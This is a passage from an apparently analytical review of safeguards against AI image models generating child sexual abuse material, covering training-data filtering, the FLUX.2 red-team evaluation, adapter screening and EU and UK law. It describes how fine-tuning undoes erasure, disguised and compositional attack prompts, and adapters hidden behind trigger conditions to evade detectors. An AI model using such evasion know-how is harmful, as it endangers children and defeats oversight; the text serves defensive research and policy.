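Filtering looks more promising in research on language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with and some without text about biology that people could misuse. They then tested the models on a public set of harmless questions about related subjects.

Their filter first searched each document for technical terms from a list. The stricter version removed every document with at least two of them, about 8% of the main training text. In the other version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents during the last stage of training and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss in the model's ability in unrelated subjects.

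The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining on the removed subject as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful topics. It quickly stopped working even after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. The same training did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subject.

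The second result comes from the text equivalent of a test for resurgence. It supports the basic argument for filtering, which is that unrelated training can bring back a concept that a safeguard has suppressed but not one the model never learned. Creţu and colleagues did not fine-tune their filtered image models on unrelated pictures, so their work doesn't show whether those models share this advantage. The advantage might be weaker if the filter missed some pictures of the concept, since the model would still have learned something from them.

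The difference under deliberate retraining is harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues concede that their models did not resist very much retraining in absolute terms, and that anyone able to do that much could continue with little extra effort. They think finding suitable text may be the more serious obstacle. The questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Common visual concepts lack this protection because pictures of them are plentiful.

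How well filtering works may also depend on the kind of knowledge being removed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works well for precise facts that appear in only a few documents, and less well for general tendencies such as using toxic language. They cite studies in which models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on everything. A visual concept such as "child" fits neither category. It shares most of its features with other things the model has to learn, so a filtered image model may start much closer to the missing concept than a filtered language model does. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study tested it.

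Some of the difference may come from how the researchers filtered the data and measured success. The words of a document usually reveal its subject, so a list of terms can catch most of what a developer wants to remove. But captions often don't mention a child who is visible in the picture, so the best caption-only detector missed about 41% of the children in CC3M. The language models had to answer hundreds of questions correctly to score well, whereas filtering fails as a safeguard for an image model if even one in a dozen of its pictures shows the unwanted combination.

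The filtered language models could still use the missing information to answer questions when the researchers put it in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave better protection against several kinds of attack. But none of the models, even those with both safeguards, withstood retraining followed by a prompt that contained the information.

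## Evidence from released models and safeguards after release

A company that releases an image model can combine data filtering with later training, so its product might resist misuse better than the single methods that researchers test. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company used one such combination to protect FLUX.2, a family of five models it released with open weights, and reports the test results.

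### The FLUX.2 evaluation

The account, dated 24 February 2026, describes two safeguards that act on the model's weights, one of which is filtering the training data. Koltermann (2026) notes in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* that public debate often turns to removing pictures of children from that data. Black Forest Labs instead removed several categories of nude and pornographic pictures, and worked with the IWF to remove known CSAM.

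The other safeguard is several rounds of fine-tuning that suppress certain concepts when the model generates images from text or edits uploaded ones. This is concept erasure in the broad sense. The company does not list the concepts or describe the training method, so the account does not show whether the method resembles ESD, adversarial training or something else.

Black Forest Labs hired the firm Cinder to attack the models before each release. Cinder tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and ran the same tests on other developers' open models. It requested forbidden content directly in some prompts and disguised the request in others. Some prompts tested composition by combining parts that were each acceptable into a request for a forbidden picture. Human labellers judged the results of about 3,800 prompts.

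The company reports that its fine-tuning reduced violations by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints, and that the FLUX.2 models produced less than a tenth as many violations as other popular open models. The results are encouraging for resistance to prompts, and the models are newer and larger than most of those studied in erasure research. However, the figures are the company's own and come from tests it commissioned.

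The account gives only relative figures, not absolute rates, so it is hard to say how difficult the models are to misuse. Suppose a developer reduced a model's ability to draw a dog in a hat by the same proportions. The table shows the number of tries needed for a 95% chance of success, at five seconds per try.

| Success rate before | Reduction | Success rate after | Tries needed | Time needed |
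|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 11.5% | 25 | 2 minutes |
| 50% | 98% | 1% | 299 | 25 minutes |
| 5% | 77% | 1.15% | 259 | 22 minutes |
| 5% | 98% | 0.1% | 2,995 | 4 hours |

The same percentage can therefore correspond to quite different levels of protection, and none of these examples comes close to the years of protection that the standard for open weights requires.

The figures also pool CSAM with non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures of identifiable people who have not agreed to them. If a tester found 20 CSAM violations and 100 intimate-imagery violations in an early checkpoint, then 15 and 10 in the final model, total violations would have fallen by 79% but CSAM violations by only 25%. For FLUX.2, CSAM violations could just as well have fallen by more than the total. Without separate figures, readers can't tell how well the safeguards block the combination of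 explicit and child imagery.

The comparison with other developers has a similar problem. Cinder tested each model on generating images from text, editing images, or both, depending on what the model could do, so the models did not all face the same attacks.

The smallest FLUX.2 models produced the fewest violations. Black Forest Labs considers this important because it expects these to be the models people run most widely on their own computers. The company made them by distillation, which trains a smaller or faster model to imitate a larger one. Distillation may have helped remove the unwanted abilities, or the small models may be less able to make complicated pictures. The published figures don't separate these effects from the effect of the fine-tuning.

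The most important limitation for open weights, which Black Forest Labs acknowledges, is that its evaluation could not directly measure whether the safeguards survive fine-tuning or the addition of an adapter. The company expects its models to be harder to modify for misuse than others, but it offers no measurements to support this. It also found that ordinary moderation removes nearly all the remaining violations, but this applies only to services that run such moderation, and a person with the weights can leave it out.

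Other developers have published commitments instead of results. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the company to separating pictures of children from adult sexual content in its training data, testing its models for CSAM within the law, describing its child-safety measures when it releases a model, and publishing yearly progress reports from 2025. The document does not say which of these measures protect a particular model or how well they work.

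### Apparent minors in pictures of adults

The FLUX.2 tests covered deliberate attempts to get forbidden pictures, but a model can also produce them for someone who asks for something else. In *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models*, Göller and Steinebach (2026) examined six prominent models with prompts that explicitly specified adults. They varied the prompts and the visible demographic features of the people, then used age-estimation models to check whether the people depicted looked adult.

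All six models produced images of people whom the programs classified as minors. *AI image generators unintentionally produce images of minors* (2026), a summary from ATHENE, the German cybersecurity research centre behind the study, reports that the researchers generated 400,000 erotic images and that the share of problematic material reached 36%.

That figure is a maximum, and it depends on the accuracy of the age estimates. A person in a synthetic picture has no true age to check against. If s is the share of pictures that really appear to show minors, t the share of those that the program catches, and f the share of adults it wrongly flags, then

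flagged share = s × t + (1 − s) × f

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a flagged share of 36% means that s is about 36%. If the program wrongly flags a fifth of adults (f = 0.2), s is about 23%. Age estimation is hardest near the eighteenth birthday, so the program is likely to flag some adults wrongly, but only a very poor program would produce the whole result through such errors.

This finding matters for the choice of what to erase. An edit that blocks the combination only when a prompt describes it would not take effect here, because the prompt asks for an adult. Erasing sexual content would address the problem more directly, since the model would then fail to draw explicit content whatever age it gave the person.

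The result also complicates using adult nudity as a lawful test of whether an edit has removed nudity, because a researcher who asks only for adults may still get pictures that appear to show minors. ATHENE warns that possessing such pictures, even unintentionally, can be a criminal offence in Germany.

### The dispute over partial barriers

Black Forest Labs argues that its safeguards raise the expertise, data and computing power that a malicious user needs, and that they work alongside moderation by the sites that host modified models. It does not claim that they make misuse impossible. On this view, a safeguard is worth having if it reduces how much abusive material people make and share, even if a determined expert can defeat it.

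The company also estimates the marginal risk of a release, meaning the danger it adds, by comparing its models with others that are already public. If an offender can already download a less protected model, releasing a better protected one adds little danger. The better protection also has limited benefit, because the offender can keep using the other model.

Creţu and colleagues wrote before the FLUX.2 account appeared, but their argument is directly relevant to it. They doubt that small barriers deter motivated offenders who share costs. They also observe that written guides and ready-made services have greatly reduced the technical skill needed to adapt a model.

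A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Let b be the share of would-be misusers whom a safeguard would stop if each worked alone, and let s be the share of those people who later obtain a modified copy from someone else. The share who end up with a working model is

(1 − b) + b × s

If the safeguard stops 90% of people working alone, and 10% of the people it stops find a modified copy of the model, 19% of the whole group succeed. If 80% of them find one, 82% succeed. The safeguard is valuable when few people find a copy and nearly useless when most do, so the developers' argument depends on moderation keeping modified copies scarce.

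It also depends on b, which the FLUX.2 evaluation did not measure. Several published erasure methods lost most of their effect after fine-tuning on harmless data, which is some reason for pessimism. FLUX.2 combines erasure with filtering, which might make the erasure more durable. Nobody can estimate b reliably until someone fine-tunes the model in a controlled and lawful test, perhaps on adult content alone.

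Both sides may be right about different people. A barrier that takes an hour to overcome could stop someone acting on impulse and prevent real harm, but it would do little against a group that plans to reuse one modified model for months. Evidence that barriers discourage casual users does not support the claim that a model is robustly unable to combine explicit and child imagery, because that claim concerns determined groups.

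### Licences and moderation by hosting sites

Black Forest Labs says that the licences for its most capable open models prohibit unlawful uses and require users to run filters. These terms give the company grounds to act against a business or website that breaks them, and it says that it issues takedown requests and may ban developers. But the terms cannot physically prevent misuse, and they are much harder to enforce against an anonymous person using the model at home.

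The company released three of the family's five models under a non-commercial licence and the two smallest under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and share software for almost any purpose. The models that are easiest to run on an ordinary computer therefore have the fewest contractual limits, although the company's tests found the fewest violations in its small models.

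Hosting sites have more practical power because many people share and find adapters through them. A site can remove an adapter, suspend the uploader's account and report suspected crimes, but it first has to find the harmful adapter among many harmless ones. Africa and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, say that sites usually rely on written descriptions, tags, user reports and inspection of generated pictures. But an uploader can write a misleading description, and generating a picture to check a suspected CSAM adapter may itself be illegal.

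To see how informative the descriptions are, the researchers collected information about 63,288 image adapters from one large site. Only 21% had the detailed training records that one popular program writes automatically. Another 45% came from a program that records little more than the base model, the length of training and a single keyword. A moderator can therefore learn much more about one adapter than about another very similar one.

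In the same survey, more than two thirds of the adapters with a known base model were made for FLUX models, counting all versions. Adding an adapter is thus a routine use of these models, and most people who do it presumably have ordinary creative aims. The FLUX.2 evaluation left out adapters, although adding them is one of the main ways people use the product.

### Screening adapters from their weights

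Africa and colleagues' screening method, published in July 2026, avoids both the description and the pictures by reading an adapter's purpose from its weights. An adapter adds a matrix of changes, ΔW, to a layer of the base model. In the simplest case,

ΔW = γ w aᵀ

where a is the pattern in the layer's input that activates the adapter, w is the direction in which the adapter pushes the layer's output, and γ is the strength of the push. For an input x, the adapter adds γ (a · x) w.

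Suppose a = (1, 0), w = (0.6, 0.8) and γ = 2. Then ΔW is [[1.2, 0], [1.6, 0]], and the input (1, 0) produces the change (1.2, 1.6), which points in the direction of w. Doubling γ doubles the size of the change but not its direction. The method uses singular value decomposition to find this direction in each chosen layer, then joins the directions into one list for the classifier.

The researchers trained 300 harmless adapters on synthetic faces that looked like adults, youths or children, and varied the training settings at random. The classifier told the three groups apart with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.993, averaged over the groups. For each group, the AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member. For example, if two child adapters score 0.9 and 0.4 and two others score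 0.6 and 0.1, the child adapter scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

On the same task, Gaussian probing, which has to run the model, scored 0.967. On a wider set of 957 adapters in seven categories, it scored 0.986, against 0.976 for the other method, and combining the two raised the score to between 0.993 and 0.995. A host could use the faster method on every upload and Gaussian probing on doubtful cases.

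AUROC measures how well a detector ranks adapters, but a host also needs to know how many false alarms to expect. If 60 of 60,000 adapters on a site are harmful, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 57 harmful adapters and about 599 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. Africa and colleagues suggest using the detector to decide which adapters people should review first, which suits this rate of false alarms better than automatic removal.

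They also tested the age detector for false alarms on 627 harmless adapters for subjects such as birds, scenes and textures, and on 100 adapters trained on people without age labels. It never confidently assigned any of them to an age group. By the rule of three, these results rule out, at about 95% confidence, a false-alarm rate above about 0.5% for the harmless subjects and above about 3% for adapters of people.

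The detector also withstood several kinds of disguise. Adding random noise to the weights or storing them less precisely hardly changed its score. When the researchers built adapters that showed a particular age only under a hidden condition, the average score fell to 0.83 but stayed at 0.96 for the child group. Two other evasion techniques were moderately effective, but the researchers withheld the details.

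The larger uncertainty comes from using a "child" score as a proxy for harm. An adapter trained on children's faces may be intended for picture books, so a high score is no evidence of abuse. A harmful adapter might also add only sexual content to a base model that already draws children well, and an age detector would not flag it. A useful screen would probably need to assess both concepts and what the base model can already generate.

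Each adapter in the experiments also had a single subject, while real ones may mix several or be combined with other adapters. Each base model needs its own detector, and the researchers did not test changes to the text encoder. Screening can help only when an adapter reaches someone willing to check it, such as a hosting site or police examining a seized computer, so it can't stop two people from exchanging files privately.

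### Legal duties on providers

The law can make a developer responsible for safeguards before release. In the European Union, a ban on AI systems that generate CSAM has applied since 2 December 2026. It forms part of amendments to the EU's AI Act, which Parliament approved on 16 June 2026 in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the ban does not cover every system capable of producing such material. A provider may not place a system on the market or put it into service in either of two cases:

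- The provider intends the system to generate or manipulate CSAM.
- The system's design, training or abilities make CSAM a result that the provider could reasonably foresee and that users could reproduce without major technical changes, and the provider has not added adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and correct known misuse.

The second case applies to general-purpose image models. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the lawmakers' reasons, which are not binding on their own but guide courts and authorities. Recital 12 treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Its examples include cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and restricting use. William Fry infers that a provider would struggle to show that contractual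 terms alone are adequate, so a licence is unlikely to be enough.

This legal test is easier to meet than the time-based standard for robust inability. It requires good current practice and a demonstrated reduction in risk, but not that undoing a safeguard be as hard as training a new model. Under Recital 12, providers should consider foreseeable attempts to get around their safeguards, but only those that need no "significant technical modification".

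Much therefore depends on how authorities classify fine-tuning and adapters. If they regard adding a ready-made adapter as a significant modification, a developer could comply with a model that resists prompts but little else. The missing measurement in the FLUX.2 evaluation becomes a legal problem as well as a scientific one if they consider it ordinary use. Recital 12 also says that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and it mentions open-source releases. This accounts for the fact that a developer cannot recall published weights, but leaves unclear what the developer must do instead.

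Accidental generation falls outside the ban on users, though other laws may still apply to them. Providers, however, may find it harder to argue that nobody could foresee the outcome, because Göller and Steinebach's published study found apparent minors in the output of six models that received only adult prompts.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, so the treatment of open models may become clearer.

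*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), which deals mainly with German law, warns that developers, researchers and company representatives can risk criminal liability for providing a model that others use to make CSAM. Targeted precautions can reduce that risk, according to the paper.

British criminal law is narrower for model developers. Neither the Protection of Children Act 1978 nor section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which is not yet in force, sets a general standard for safeguards like the one in the EU's second case. Section 72 depends on the developer's intention, so someone who releases a general-purpose model in good faith would probably not commit that offence, even if the edit later proves easy to undo. In the EU, the same developer would have to show that the safeguards were adequate.
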